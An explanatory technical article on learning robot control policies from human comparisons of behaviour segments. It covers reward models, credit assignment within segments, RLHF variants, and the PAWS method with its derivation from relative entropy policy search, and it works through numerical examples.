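# Learning policies from human preferences with segment-level advantages

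## Comparisons of behaviour and the problem of crediting single steps

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a machine to act by asking people which of two pieces of behaviour is better. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions that earns a high total reward. An engineer ordinarily writes the reward as a formula, but for many tasks nobody knows how. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. A simple formula over the robot's sensor readings will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. Someone who can perform the task could demonstrate it instead, but some robots have too many joints, or are shaped too differently from a human, for a person to control. Even then, a person can usually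 watch two clips and pick the better one.

The person judges a whole clip, but the robot has to choose one action at a time, so it is hard to tell which actions led to the judgment. Many of the differences between methods in this field come from how they handle this problem.

### The basic terms, on one task

In one task from Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm, the arm must pull a hinged door by its handle until the door reaches a target angle. Time runs in discrete steps. The **state** is the situation at one step, including where the gripper is and how far the door has swung. The **action** is the command the arm then carries out, such as a small movement of the gripper. The **policy** is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state, and training adjusts this rule. A **trajectory** is the sequence of states and actions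 in one full attempt at the door. A **segment** is a short run of consecutive states and actions cut from a trajectory.

The **reward** is a number that belongs to a single step. Suppose the door task pays 1 on the step when the door reaches its target angle and 0 on every other step. The **return** is the sum of the rewards from some step onward, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

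return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The **value** of a state, V(s), is the expected return from following the policy from that state onwards. The **Q-function**, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The **advantage**, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better or worse action a is than the policy's average behaviour in state s.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and a gripper is five correct moves away from an open door. Under the best possible policy, the reward arrives on the fifth step, so the value of this state is 0.9⁴, or about 0.656. An action that leaves the gripper where it is delays the reward by a step, so its Q is 0.9⁵, or about 0.590, and its advantage is about −0.066. The right move has a Q of 0.656 and an advantage of zero, which is the highest advantage any action can have against the best policy. *Models of human preference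 for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) calls this version of the quantity the **optimal advantage**. Both actions earn an immediate reward of 0 but have different advantages, so it matters whether one reads a learned score for a step as a reward or as an advantage.

In preference-based learning, the program receives **preference comparisons** instead of these numbers. Each comparison is a judgement that one of two segments is better than the other.

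### Why people compare short segments

Whole trajectories are slow to judge. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) gives the example of autonomous driving, where a person would have to compare two drives that each last for hours. Many short comparisons can also provide more information than a few long ones for the same amount of footage, because the answer to a two-way question carries at most one bit, however long the clips are.

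Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds. Their contractors took three to five seconds to judge the average pair, and each experiment with real people took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. They gathered roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work that asked about whole trajectories, with less than ten times the human effort.

Comparing two single steps would leave no doubt about which step was preferred. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues for labelling at this level because a single frame of a video game can be easier to label than a full video, and labels on single states can give a richer training signal. In tests on simulated robots, however, Christiano and colleagues would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results from single frames as from clips. People took a while to work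 out what was happening in very short clips, and judging time grew in proportion to clip length only beyond a certain length. Longer clips were more informative per clip but less informative per frame, so the team looked for the shortest length at which judging time had begun to grow in proportion. That length may still have been too short for some tasks. On the Atari game Qbert, the program never learned to beat the first level from human labels, and the team suspects that short clips of this game were confusing to judge.

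In the door task too, a still image of a gripper beside a handle doesn't show whether the arm is about to pull or has just let go. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) also holds that segments of length one give too little context for a reliable judgement. Its main experiments, on the door and nine other Meta-World tasks, use segments of 64 steps. For two of the tasks, ten people provided labels by watching pairs of videos side by side. They had to choose one video from each pair, whereas Christiano's team let people call a tie or decline to compare.

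### From step scores to a predicted choice

To learn from such labels, a method needs a formula that turns scores into a predicted choice. Most methods use the **Bradley-Terry model**, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Give every step a score, and let S be the sum of the scores in a segment. Then

P(segment 1 preferred) = logistic(S₁ − S₂), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Equal sums give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other.

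A **utility model** is a learned function that assigns the scores. The formula is the same whatever the scores represent, and *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) writes it with an unspecified function g for the step score. If g is a reward, S is the segment's **partial return**, the sum of its rewards. If g is the optimal advantage, S is the negative of the segment's regret. Partial return and regret are competing accounts of what people judge.

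Training needs a measure of how badly the predictions fit the answers. Let μ be 1 if the person chose segment 1, 0 if the person chose segment 2, and ½ for a tie. The **cross-entropy loss** for one comparison is

loss = −[μ log P + (1 − μ) log(1 − P)].

If one segment has a lead of 1, the loss is −log 0.731, about 0.31, when the person chose that segment, and −log 0.269, about 1.31, when they chose the other. Training changes the utility model to lower the total loss over all comparisons, which amounts to raising the probability of the choices people made. To correct for human error, Christiano's team assumed a 10% chance that an answer is random, because people make mistakes at a constant rate even when one segment is plainly better, while the uncorrected formula would have that rate fall toward zero.

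The loss depends only on the difference S₁ − S₂, so adding the same constant to both sums does not change it. The comparisons therefore do not determine the overall level of the scores. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov et al., 2023) describes this as a risk for reward learning. Christiano's team addressed it by rescaling the learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread. Rescaling does not determine how each sum should be divided among its steps.

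### One label, many scorings

In a five-step segment from the door task, the gripper might hook the handle on the first step and pull on the next four. A person might prefer this segment to one whose scores sum to 0. Here are three ways to score the preferred segment.

| Scores of the five steps | Sum | Predicted chance of this choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
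| (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| (−1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 73% | 0.31 |

The top row gives all the credit to hooking the handle, and the middle row spreads it evenly. The bottom row treats hooking the handle as a mistake that the pulling made up for. The comparison cannot distinguish between these, because it requires only that the five unknown numbers add up to 1. Taranovic and colleagues illustrate this with four pairs of five-step segments in which the step scores differ but the sums agree, so the label is the same every time.

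This is a case of **temporal credit assignment**, which means deciding how much each step contributed to a judgement or result that covers many steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning also involves this problem: if a door opens on the last step, the algorithm has to work out which earlier actions led to it. Hejna and colleagues attribute two common difficulties to this, noisy estimates of how to change the policy and unstable estimates of value. In ordinary reinforcement learning, however, the rewards are given. A method that first learns rewards from comparisons and then runs reinforcement learning on them has to assign credit twice, and the second time it relies on the rewards it learned the first time.

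The slope of the loss with respect to a step's score is −(1 − P) for every step in the preferred segment, whatever happened on that step. If the scores were separate entries in a table, all starting at zero, training on this one comparison would raise all five by the same amount. Of the many possible scorings, it would produce the flat one, even if only hooking the handle mattered. In a neural network, changing one state's score also changes the scores of similar states, so the scores need not be exactly equal, but nearly flat scores do occur in practice. In *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) plotted the learned rewards along segments of a box-closing task from Meta-World. A standard reward model's scores were almost flat within each segment, while the true reward was not. A more elaborate model, which processes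 the whole segment with a transformer, gave more varied scores, but they were still far from the true reward.

The loss keeps pushing two segments apart after the preferred one is ahead, but the push weakens as the lead grows. It is 0.5 when the sums are equal, 0.27 at a lead of 1, and 0.05 at a lead of 3. Gao and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they attribute the flat scoring to the push stopping once the preferred segment leads. A better explanation is that the push, whatever its strength, acts on the sum. They also cite psychological evidence that people's judgements of an experience often depend on a few decisive moments. If that is true of robot clips, the flat scoring will usually be wrong.

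The utility models that produce these scores fit the label equally well, but they can train different policies because a policy acts one step at a time. Suppose that training copies each recorded action with a weight of e raised to its score, a simple form of a common rule. With the scores (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), the action that hooked the handle gets a weight of 2.72 and the four pulls get 1 each. With the flat scores, every action gets 1.22. With the bottom row of the table, hooking the handle gets 0.37 and each pull gets 1.65, so the policy learns to pull the handle but not to hook it first.

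Taranovic and colleagues describe the problem as a distribution shift between training and use, because researchers fit the model to sums over segments and then query it on single steps. They argue that this mismatch causes the harm, and not merely the lack of finer labels. A single comparison is the extreme case. A large set of comparisons may narrow the possible ways to credit each step, because similar steps recur in many segments.

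### Fixed data and fresh data

How far a wrong score can spread depends partly on where the segments come from. In **offline learning**, the method uses a fixed set of segments and never runs the new policy to gather more. Taranovic and colleagues used this approach in their experiments. For each task, they recorded behaviour from four policies that ranged from poor to expert, and trained on 50 or 500 comparisons. This requires no further robot trials, but a policy that strays from the recorded behaviour ends up in states the data doesn't cover, as Hejna and colleagues also point out.

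In **online learning**, the policy produces new behaviour during training and people label it. Christiano and colleagues ran three processes side by side. The policy acted and improved against the current reward estimate, a person compared pairs of its recent segments, and the program refitted the reward estimate to all the answers so far. They also tried collecting every label at the start, and the results were poor. In the game of Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies. The policy still went on playing in this test and only the labels were old, so it was not fully offline learning, but the result shows the benefit of labelling throughout training. Once a policy acts on a mistaken score, its next clips may show the mistake, and new labels can correct it. However, somebody has to be available for as long as training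 runs.

Researchers have built four kinds of method on these comparisons. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF; Christiano et al.) fits a reward to each step and then optimises the policy against that reward. PAWS (Taranovic et al.) adds up learned advantages over a segment and uses the total to give every action in the segment the same weight. Contrastive Preference Learning (Hejna et al.) adjusts the policy until its action probabilities predict which segments people prefer, without a separate utility model. SP3O (Assmus et al.) uses fresh comparisons of segments to estimate how a small change in the policy would affect its expected return, then updates the policy in the direction that raises that return.

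## Learning a reward for each step and then optimising it

Standard RLHF turns human comparisons into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem by learning a reward for each step. An algorithm that expects a reward at every step can then optimise these learned rewards without modification.

### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues start with a randomly initialised policy, which moves the robot more or less aimlessly, and people compare clips of its behaviour. In the robotics tasks, a quarter of all comparisons came from this stage, which gave the reward network data to learn from early on.

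The reward network takes the robot's observation and action at one step and outputs one number. For the robots it was a small network with two layers of 64 units, and for Atari games it was an image network that took the last four frames as input. Training fits the summed outputs to people's choices with the cross-entropy loss. The team trained three such networks on different random samples of the comparisons and averaged their outputs. To choose which pairs to show people, the program drew ten times as many candidates as it needed and kept those on which the three networks' predictions differed most. This rule was crude, and on some tasks random pairs worked better.

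A standard algorithm then trains the policy on the learned rewards. The team used policy gradient methods because they work well when the reward keeps changing. These methods raise the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected. Labelling continues throughout training, but at a decreasing rate.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match reinforcement learning on the true reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic labels to equally efficient. A program generates synthetic labels by always choosing the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 of them, the method did slightly better than reinforcement learning on the true reward. The team's explanation is that the learned reward was better shaped, meaning it also gave credit for behaviour that usually comes before success, and so guided the policy earlier.

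Learning was harder on Atari. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the method learned substantially on most of the seven games tested, but on Breakout and Space Invaders, training on even synthetic labels never matched training on the true reward. On the driving game Enduro, training on human labels beat the standard algorithm, which rarely passed a car by chance, because people rewarded any progress towards passing one.

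Each result with human labels comes from a single run, so the small differences between human and synthetic labels are weak evidence. The more striking demonstrations had no true reward to compare against. In one, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a researcher less than an hour. These 2017 results were the first evidence that the approach could work with large neural networks at an affordable price. 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing cost about $25.

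### The offline version

When there is no simulator or robot to run, the loop becomes a pipeline with two phases. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement. A reward model learns from a small set of comparisons, then scores every step in a much larger set of unlabelled recordings. An offline algorithm then learns a policy from the scored recordings.

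The usual choice of algorithm is implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine introduced in 2021, and the combination goes by the name P-IQL. IQL trains three networks on recorded steps, where s′ is the state that follows s:

- Q(s, a) moves towards r + γV(s′).
- V(s) moves towards the upper end of the Q-values of recorded actions.
- The policy copies each recorded action with weight exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))), where β sets how strongly it favours the better ones.

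The middle rule uses a lopsided squared error. At a setting of 0.9, an error counts nine times as much when V is too low as when V is too high by the same amount, so V settles near the value of the better recorded actions. IQL therefore never has to estimate the value of an action that the recordings don't contain. Such estimates would be guesses, and a policy that chose the action with the highest estimate would often choose one whose value was badly overestimated.

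Versions of P-IQL differ in what they feed to IQL. Taranovic and colleagues, who use P-IQL as a baseline, give IQL a learned advantage as its target, while *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) uses a learned reward.

### Letting a step's score depend on its history

Kim and colleagues object to two assumptions in the ordinary reward model. The first is that a step's reward depends only on the current state and action. People watch a clip's steps in order, and earlier events affect how they judge later ones. The second is that every step counts equally in the sum, however decisive it was.

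Their model is a transformer, a network whose attention layers let each step draw on information from other steps. One part reads the segment in order and gives each step a reward r̂ₜ that depends on everything up to that step. Another part looks at the whole segment at once and gives each step a weight wₜ. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The score of a segment is then

S = w₁r̂₁ + w₂r̂₂ + … + w_N r̂_N,

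and the Bradley-Terry formula and the loss stay as they were. In a maze task, the learned weights rose sharply when the robot turned towards the goal and when it flipped over.

Policy training doesn't use the weights. IQL receives only r̂ₜ, computed from the most recent steps. Suppose two steps both have a reward of 2, but one has a weight of 0.5 and the other has a weight of 0.1. They contribute 1 and 0.2 to the comparison, but IQL receives a reward of 2 for each. The policy therefore doesn't benefit from what the model learned about which step mattered more. Kim and colleagues list using the weights in reinforcement learning as future work.

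To test the model, they labelled 100 to 1,000 comparisons per task themselves. On four maze tasks it averaged 49 points, compared with 20 for an ordinary step reward and 59 for IQL with the true reward. It also learned a double backflip from 300 comparisons. The ordinary model failed at this task because its reward depends only on the current step, so it can't reflect how many rotations came before.

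Part of its lead elsewhere seems to come from implementation. On recordings of a one-legged hopping robot, Kim and colleagues report scores of 84.5 for their model and 11.6 for the ordinary one. Gao and colleagues reimplemented both for their work on hindsight and got 77.4 and 64.3. They note that choices such as reward normalisation can matter a great deal. They did not rerun the maze tasks, where the case for using history is strongest.

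### What a policy gains from step scores

A reward model can score behaviour of any length, including behaviour that nobody has compared. In online learning, a few hundred labels can therefore guide a policy through millions of steps. When learning is offline, the policy can also learn from unlabelled recordings, which usually far outnumber the labelled ones.

The value function also carries credit across segment boundaries. Suppose one segment of the door task shows the arm approaching the handle and the next shows the door swinging open. If the final step earns a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the value ten steps earlier is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, even if a segment boundary falls between them. People only need to recognise that an open door is good, and the algorithm learns that approaching the handle leads there. This depends on the learned score behaving like a reward rather than an advantage,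 which already takes the future into account.

Step scores can also preserve good steps inside a bad segment. Suppose the gripper hooks the handle, which scores 1, and then pushes the wrong way for four steps, which score −0.5 each. The segment's sum is −1. If every action is weighted by e raised to that sum, hooking the handle gets a weight of 0.37, the same as each wrong push. If each action is weighted by e raised to its own score, hooking the handle gets 2.72 and each push gets 0.61. Taranovic and colleagues expect weights for single steps to do better when quality varies a lot within a segment. In their own experiments, quality varied mostly between segments, and P-IQL and the Preference Transformer both trailed PAWS on average.

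All of these benefits depend on step scores that are roughly right.

### How much ambiguity remains

Taranovic and colleagues call credit within a segment fundamentally ambiguous. This is true of a single comparison, but a set of comparisons can determine much more. The argument below is derived from the Bradley-Terry formula and does not come from any of these papers.

Let x stand for a step, meaning a state together with an action, and let g(x) be its score. Call a segment feasible if the environment can produce it. Suppose that two scoring functions, g and g′, predict the same choice probabilities for every pair of feasible segments of N steps. The prediction depends only on the difference between two sums, so g and g′ must agree on every such difference. This happens exactly when h = g − g′ has the same sum over every feasible segment:

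h(x₀) + h(x₁) + … + h(x_{N−1}) = C.

A run of N + 1 steps contains two overlapping segments of N steps, one from x₀ to x_{N−1} and one from x₁ to x_N. They differ only in x₀ and x_N, so subtracting the first segment's sum from the second's leaves g(x_N) − g(x₀). Comparing the two segments therefore amounts to comparing those two steps.

The three scorings of the five-step door segment, which a single comparison could not distinguish, show the effect. Suppose the arm pulls for one more step, with the same score as the other pulls, and we compare the original segment with the one that starts a step later. The later segment omits the step where the arm hooks the handle and adds a pull.

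| Scores of the original five steps | Original sum | Later sum | Predicted chance of choosing the later segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 27% |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| (−1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 2.5 | 82% |

Nobody has to judge this awkward pair directly. It is enough to compare each of the two segments with the same third segment.

Both functions must give the same g(x_N) − g(x₀), so h(x_N) = h(x₀) for any two steps that lie N apart on some trajectory. If chains of such pairs connect all the steps, h is the same everywhere, and the comparisons determine the scores up to a constant. When all episodes have the same length, adding a constant to every reward does not change which policy is best. When episodes can end early, a positive constant encourages the robot to keep going and a negative one encourages it to finish. Christiano and colleagues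 removed variable-length episodes from their tasks because the moment of ending gives away information about the task, but the change also made the constant harmless.

In repetitive environments, overlapping segments can fail to identify the score of each step. If a robot's gait always repeats every 16 steps and each segment has 64 steps, every segment contains exactly four cycles. Adding 1 to the score of the step where the left foot lands and subtracting 1 where the right foot lands then leaves every segment's sum unchanged. Overlapping segments add no information because x₀ and x₆₄ are the same point in the gait, so no number of comparisons can recover the scores. Segments of 63 steps would recover them up to a constant, because 63 and 16 have no common factor greater than 1.

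Learning a policy mostly requires comparing the actions available in the same state. If two segments share their first N − 1 steps and then take different actions, a and b, in the same state s, their sums differ by g(s, a) − g(s, b). So in any state that the robot can reach after N − 1 steps, complete comparisons determine the gap between any two actions, even if some cyclic ambiguity remains. The exception is states that occur only near the start of an episode, because fewer than N − 1 steps precede them.

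All this assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is correct and that labels are unlimited. In practice, the useful differences are small. If g(x_N) and g(x₀) differ by 0.1, people choose the better of the two overlapping segments 52.5% of the time. After 400 labels on that one pair, the standard error is still 2.5 percentage points, as large as the difference from chance. Taranovic and colleagues had 50 or 500 comparisons for a whole task. A neural network needs fewer labels because it can pool evidence from similar steps in many segments, but researchers find nearly flat rewards in trained models, which suggests that it often doesn't pool enough. Synthetic labels from a program that always picks the higher sum have a further limitation, because they show which step is better but not by how much.

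So the claim that comparisons leave the reward ambiguous is too strong in general, but fair when there are only a few hundred of them. Verma and Metcalf (2024) largely agree in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*. They write that with enough data, one can learn a reward that matches people's preferences everywhere, but with too little, the choice among the rewards that fit the data becomes arbitrary.

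### Bringing in other information

When labels are too scarce to narrow the choice of reward function, Verma and Metcalf also use a model of how the environment behaves. A transformer learns to predict the next state from the steps so far, and they treat its attention weights, which show which steps it relied on, as a measure of each step's importance. If a segment's predicted rewards add up to G and a step has weight α, the method pulls that step's predicted reward towards αG by adding a squared error to the usual loss.

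This needs no extra labels, but it needs a policy that keeps interacting with the environment. It also assumes that the steps that help a network predict the future are the ones that influence a person's preference. Because the weights are never negative, every target in a segment has the same sign as the segment's total. The method therefore pulls the reward for a mistake in a good segment upwards.

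On Meta-World tasks, the method reached 66% of the success rate of an agent trained on the true reward, against 56% for PEBBLE, the algorithm it extends. On simulated locomotion, it reached 59%, against 48% for PEBBLE. Spreading G evenly over the steps did about as well as PEBBLE, so the attention weights do help. But the labels were synthetic, produced by a program that adds up true rewards without focusing on decisive moments. The gains therefore can't confirm the assumption about human attention, and Verma and Metcalf leave testing it to future work.

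Hindsight Preference Learning is motivated by the way lucky outcomes can mislead a reward model. Gao and colleagues give an example in which a risky action leads to a good state 10% of the time and a bad state 90% of the time, while a safe action always leads to a neutral state. The safe action is better on average, but in their four comparisons the risky action's good outcome beats the safe action twice and its bad outcome loses to it once. They trained an ordinary reward model on these comparisons 500 times. Every run predicted all the labels correctly, but almost half gave the risky action a higher reward than the safe one.

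To fix this, they make a step's reward depend on what happens next in the segment. This way, the risky action earns a high reward only when the good state follows. The offline algorithm needs one number per step, so the method averages this reward over the likely futures after that step, which it estimates from unlabelled recordings. It therefore needs a large unlabelled dataset in which good and bad luck occur about as often as in reality.

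The gamble is less damaging to standard RLHF than it looks. Every segment in the example starts with the gamble, so the exception for the start of an episode applies, and the comparisons don't determine how the reward is divided between the risky action and the state after it. With no discounting, a value function values the risky action at 0.1 times the total reward for the lucky path plus 0.9 times the total for the unlucky path, however each total is divided between the two steps. If the totals are about the right size, reinforcement learning will still choose the safe action. Gao and colleagues accept that this can happen. The wrong split does harm when a method weights actions directly by their learned rewards, or when the value function is inaccurate.

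The method's gains were uneven with human labels. On demonstrations of a robot hand turning a pen, it scored 70.9 against 14.1 for the ordinary reward model, though its results varied widely between runs. On another set of pen recordings, it scored 33.1, barely above the 31.1 from imitating the preferred segments. The ordinary reward model did slightly better on one of the two walking datasets.

Search-based credit assignment, by Gao and colleagues (not the team behind Hindsight Preference Learning), relies on one demonstration of an expert policy completing the task. For each step in a labelled segment, the method finds the most similar step in the demonstration and measures the distance d between them. The step's weight is proportional to exp(−d/τ), where τ controls how sharply the weights favour close matches, and the weights in a segment sum to 1. The reward model then fits the comparisons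 using the weighted sum of step rewards. When τ is very large, all the weights become equal and the method reduces to the ordinary one.

Someone therefore has to be able to perform the task, which comparisons were meant to make unnecessary. The method also assumes that the steps that matter are those that resemble expert behaviour. This suits a segment whose decisive step is a success, but a decisive mistake unlike anything in the demonstration gets a small weight.

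The gains were large on some tasks. With 200 synthetic labels, the method succeeded 75% of the time on a sweeping task, against 23% for the ordinary reward model, and 41% of the time on a box-closing task, against 2%. On a lever-pulling task, the ordinary model already succeeded 95% of the time, which left little room for improvement. Imitating the demonstration alone gave about 17% on sweeping and 18% on box-closing, so the comparisons contributed to the gains. With 200 labels from people, the method reached 56% on box-closing, against 19% for the Preference Transformer, which had no demonstration.

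## Weighting whole segments by a learned advantage

The fixes to standard RLHF are all meant to make the scores of individual steps more accurate. PAWS (Preference Learning with Advantage-Weighted Segments) also learns a score for each step, but it trains the policy using only the sum of those scores over a segment.

### Why the sum is safer than its parts

Taranovic and colleagues object to training a utility model on sums and then using it to score single steps. If the model scores one step 2 too high and another step in the same segment 2 too low, the sum is still right and the loss doesn't change. If a policy update then weights each action by e raised to its own score, one action's weight is about 7.4 times too large and the other's is too small by the same factor. An update that uses the sum is unaffected. Because training removes only the errors that add up over a segment, not those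 that cancel, a model can rank segments well while scoring their steps badly.

Their term for this mismatch, distribution shift, fits their transformer utility model better than their plain network. The transformer reads a whole segment before it scores the steps, so a single step on its own is unlike any input it met in training. The plain network scores each step separately, so its inputs are the same kind of thing in training and in use, but nothing in training checked its individual outputs. The mismatch harms this model only because the comparisons leave the step scores loosely determined, and enough comparisons, or labels on single steps, would fix that. With a few hundred comparisons, both models are best used for the kind of judgement they were trained to make.

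### From comparisons to a policy

PAWS first fits a utility model, then calculates how much more often each recorded segment should occur, and finally trains a policy to imitate the segments in those new proportions.

**Fitting the advantage.** Let A(s, a) be the learned score of a step and A(τ) the sum of these scores over a segment τ, which is the **segment advantage**. For each comparison, the loss is

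loss = −log logistic(A(winner) − A(loser)).

This is the cross-entropy loss from before, without ties. A is called an advantage because of a theory of what people judge, not because the loss forces it to be one. Training stops when the model predicts held-out comparisons well enough, or after a fixed number of updates.

**Reweighting the segments.** Let p_D(τ) be the probability of a segment in the recorded data. PAWS looks for a new distribution p over segments with the highest expected segment advantage. With no other condition, the answer would put all the probability on the one segment with the highest score, which may well be a segment that the model overrates. PAWS therefore limits how far p can move from the data. It measures the distance with the **Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence**,

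KL(p ‖ p_D) = Σ p(τ) log(p(τ) / p_D(τ)),

which is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as p concentrates on fewer segments. The problem is to maximise Σ p(τ)A(τ) while keeping the KL divergence at or below a bound ε and the probabilities summing to 1.

The standard way to solve such a problem is to attach a price to each constraint, called a Lagrange multiplier. With a price λ on the divergence and β on the sum of the probabilities, the quantity to maximise becomes

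Σ p(τ) [A(τ) − λ log(p(τ) / p_D(τ)) − β] + λε + β.

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each p(τ) is zero:

A(τ) − λ log(p(τ) / p_D(τ)) − λ − β = 0.

Solving for p(τ) gives the new distribution p*, where the terms in λ and β only set the overall scale:

p*(τ) ∝ p_D(τ) exp(A(τ) / λ).

The method multiplies each recorded segment's original probability by a weight that grows exponentially with the segment's advantage. The weights are very unequal when λ is small and become nearly equal as λ increases.

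**Extracting the policy.** A robot can't act on a distribution over segments. It needs a policy, π_θ, where θ stands for the weights of the policy network. Running this policy would produce segments with probability

p_θ(τ) = p(s₀) × π_θ(a₀ | s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π_θ(a₁ | s₁) × …

The factors of p_θ(τ) alternate between the policy's choices and the environment's responses. PAWS chooses θ to minimise KL(p* ‖ p_θ), which is equivalent to maximising the average of log p_θ(τ) under p*. Since p* is a reweighted version of the data, this average needs only recorded segments. The reverse divergence, KL(p_θ ‖ p*), would need segments from the new policy, which an offline method can't collect.

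The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log p_θ(τ) = log p(s₀) + Σ log p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) + Σ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ).

How the arm starts and how the door responds to a pull don't depend on θ, so changing θ leaves the first two terms as they were. They add a constant to the objective and can't affect which θ is best. What remains is

maximise Σ_τ exp(A(τ) / λ) Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ).

PAWS therefore works without a model of the transition probabilities. It raises the log-probability of every recorded action, as behaviour cloning does, but gives all the actions in a segment the same weight, exp(A(τ)/λ). The policy step of implicit Q-learning uses the same exponential form, but with a separate weight for each action. PAWS also needs no Q-function or value function, because an advantage already accounts for the future. If the learned scores behave like rewards instead, PAWS cannot carry credit from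 one segment to an earlier one.

### The origin in relative entropy policy search

The constrained problem comes from an algorithm called relative entropy policy search (REPS). Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010), in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, pointed out that the usual goal of reinforcement learning, the highest expected return, makes no reference to data. A learner that pursues this goal from limited samples can write off whole regions where it has tried only bad actions. They therefore capped the relative entropy, another name for the KL divergence, between the observed data and the behaviour of the new policy. In its usual form, their update is

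π(a | s) ∝ q(s, a) exp(δ(s, a) / η).

Here q(s, a) is how often the data contain action a in state s, and η has the same role as λ. The Bellman error δ(s, a) is the reward plus the expected value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. Much like an advantage, it measures how much better an action is than the value function predicted.

The original REPS used one weight per step, which was possible because the environment supplied a reward at every step. PAWS is closer to the episodic form, which Peters and colleagues mention briefly and *Inferring Smooth Control* (Watson and Peters, 2022) writes out in full. Episodic REPS weights a whole attempt by the exponential of its return. PAWS replaces the return with a learned segment advantage and uses a fixed dataset instead of fresh attempts.

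PAWS also drops the REPS constraint that the new distribution over states must be one that the new policy would sustain in the actual environment. Peters and colleagues derived their value function from the multipliers on this constraint. PAWS reweights segments freely, so p* may be a distribution that no policy could produce.

In the gamble from the work on hindsight, the risky action turns out well only 10% of the time. Suppose that the utility model gives the lucky segments 2, the unlucky ones −2 and the safe ones 0, and that the data contain both actions equally often. With λ = 0.5, the average weight of the risky action is 0.1 × 54.6 + 0.9 × 0.02, or about 5.5, against 1 for the safe action, so the trained policy takes the gamble 85% of the time. The transition probabilities have dropped out of the objective, but the weights still depend on luck. With λ = 4, the policy still gambles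 42% of the time, even though the risky action has an average score of −1.6. *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search* (2019) identifies the REPS update, when the bound is small, with a policy gradient that is sensitive to risk as well as to the average return.

A true advantage would prevent the problem, because the advantage of the gamble is an average over its outcomes and so is the same in lucky and unlucky segments. The problem arises if people favor good outcomes and the model learns to score the states that follow the gamble.

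REPS and PAWS also differ in how often they update. REPS normally collects new data after each update, so ε limits only one step of many. PAWS computes its weights once, so ε limits the total departure from the data. Both depend on what the data contain. In a simulated table-tennis task, REPS started from a policy that succeeded about 24% of the time and got stuck at about 39%, while a better starting policy led to success rates of up to 59%. PAWS can't collect better data later, so it should depend on its recordings at least as much. It may combine a good approach from one segment with a good pull from another, but it has little chance of finding a movement that no segment contains.

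### Setting λ by the effective sample size

The bound ε determines λ. In the original method, the right λ is the one that minimises the dual function

g(λ) = λε + λ log(average of exp(A(τ) / λ) over the data).

The user has to choose ε, and a good value is hard to guess. Taranovic and colleagues note that it depends on the number of action dimensions and the size of the dataset. This is partly because reweighting K equally likely segments cannot produce a divergence above log K, which is 1.1 for three segments and 6.9 for a thousand. Watson and Peters make a similar complaint about REPS, and add that estimating the dual function from too few samples may give a λ that violates the bound.

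PAWS instead asks the user how many segments should effectively contribute to the update. If segment i has weight wᵢ = exp(A(τᵢ)/λ), the **effective sample size** is

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size, n_eff, is K when K segments have equal weights and close to 1 when a single weight dominates. Suppose that three segments have advantages of 2, 0 and −2. With λ = 1, their weights are 7.39, 1 and 0.14, so n_eff = 72.7 / 55.6, or about 1.31. Raising λ to 4 increases n_eff to 2.59.

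| λ | Weights | Share of total weight | Expected advantage | KL from data | n_eff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 54.6, 1, 0.02 | 98.2%, 1.8%, 0.0% | 1.96 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 7.39, 1, 0.14 | 86.7%, 11.7%, 1.6% | 1.70 | 0.66 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 1.65, 1, 0.61 | 50.6%, 30.7%, 18.6% | 0.64 | 0.08 | 2.59 |
| 100 | 1.02, 1, 0.98 | 34.0%, 33.3%, 32.7% | 0.03 | 0.00 | 3.00 |

As λ grows, the weights approach 1 and PAWS becomes behaviour cloning, which imitates all segments equally, regardless of their advantage. As λ shrinks, the expected advantage rises but depends on fewer segments, so any error in the top segment's score matters more. The effective sample size never falls as λ rises, so a simple search finds the λ that gives the desired sample size.

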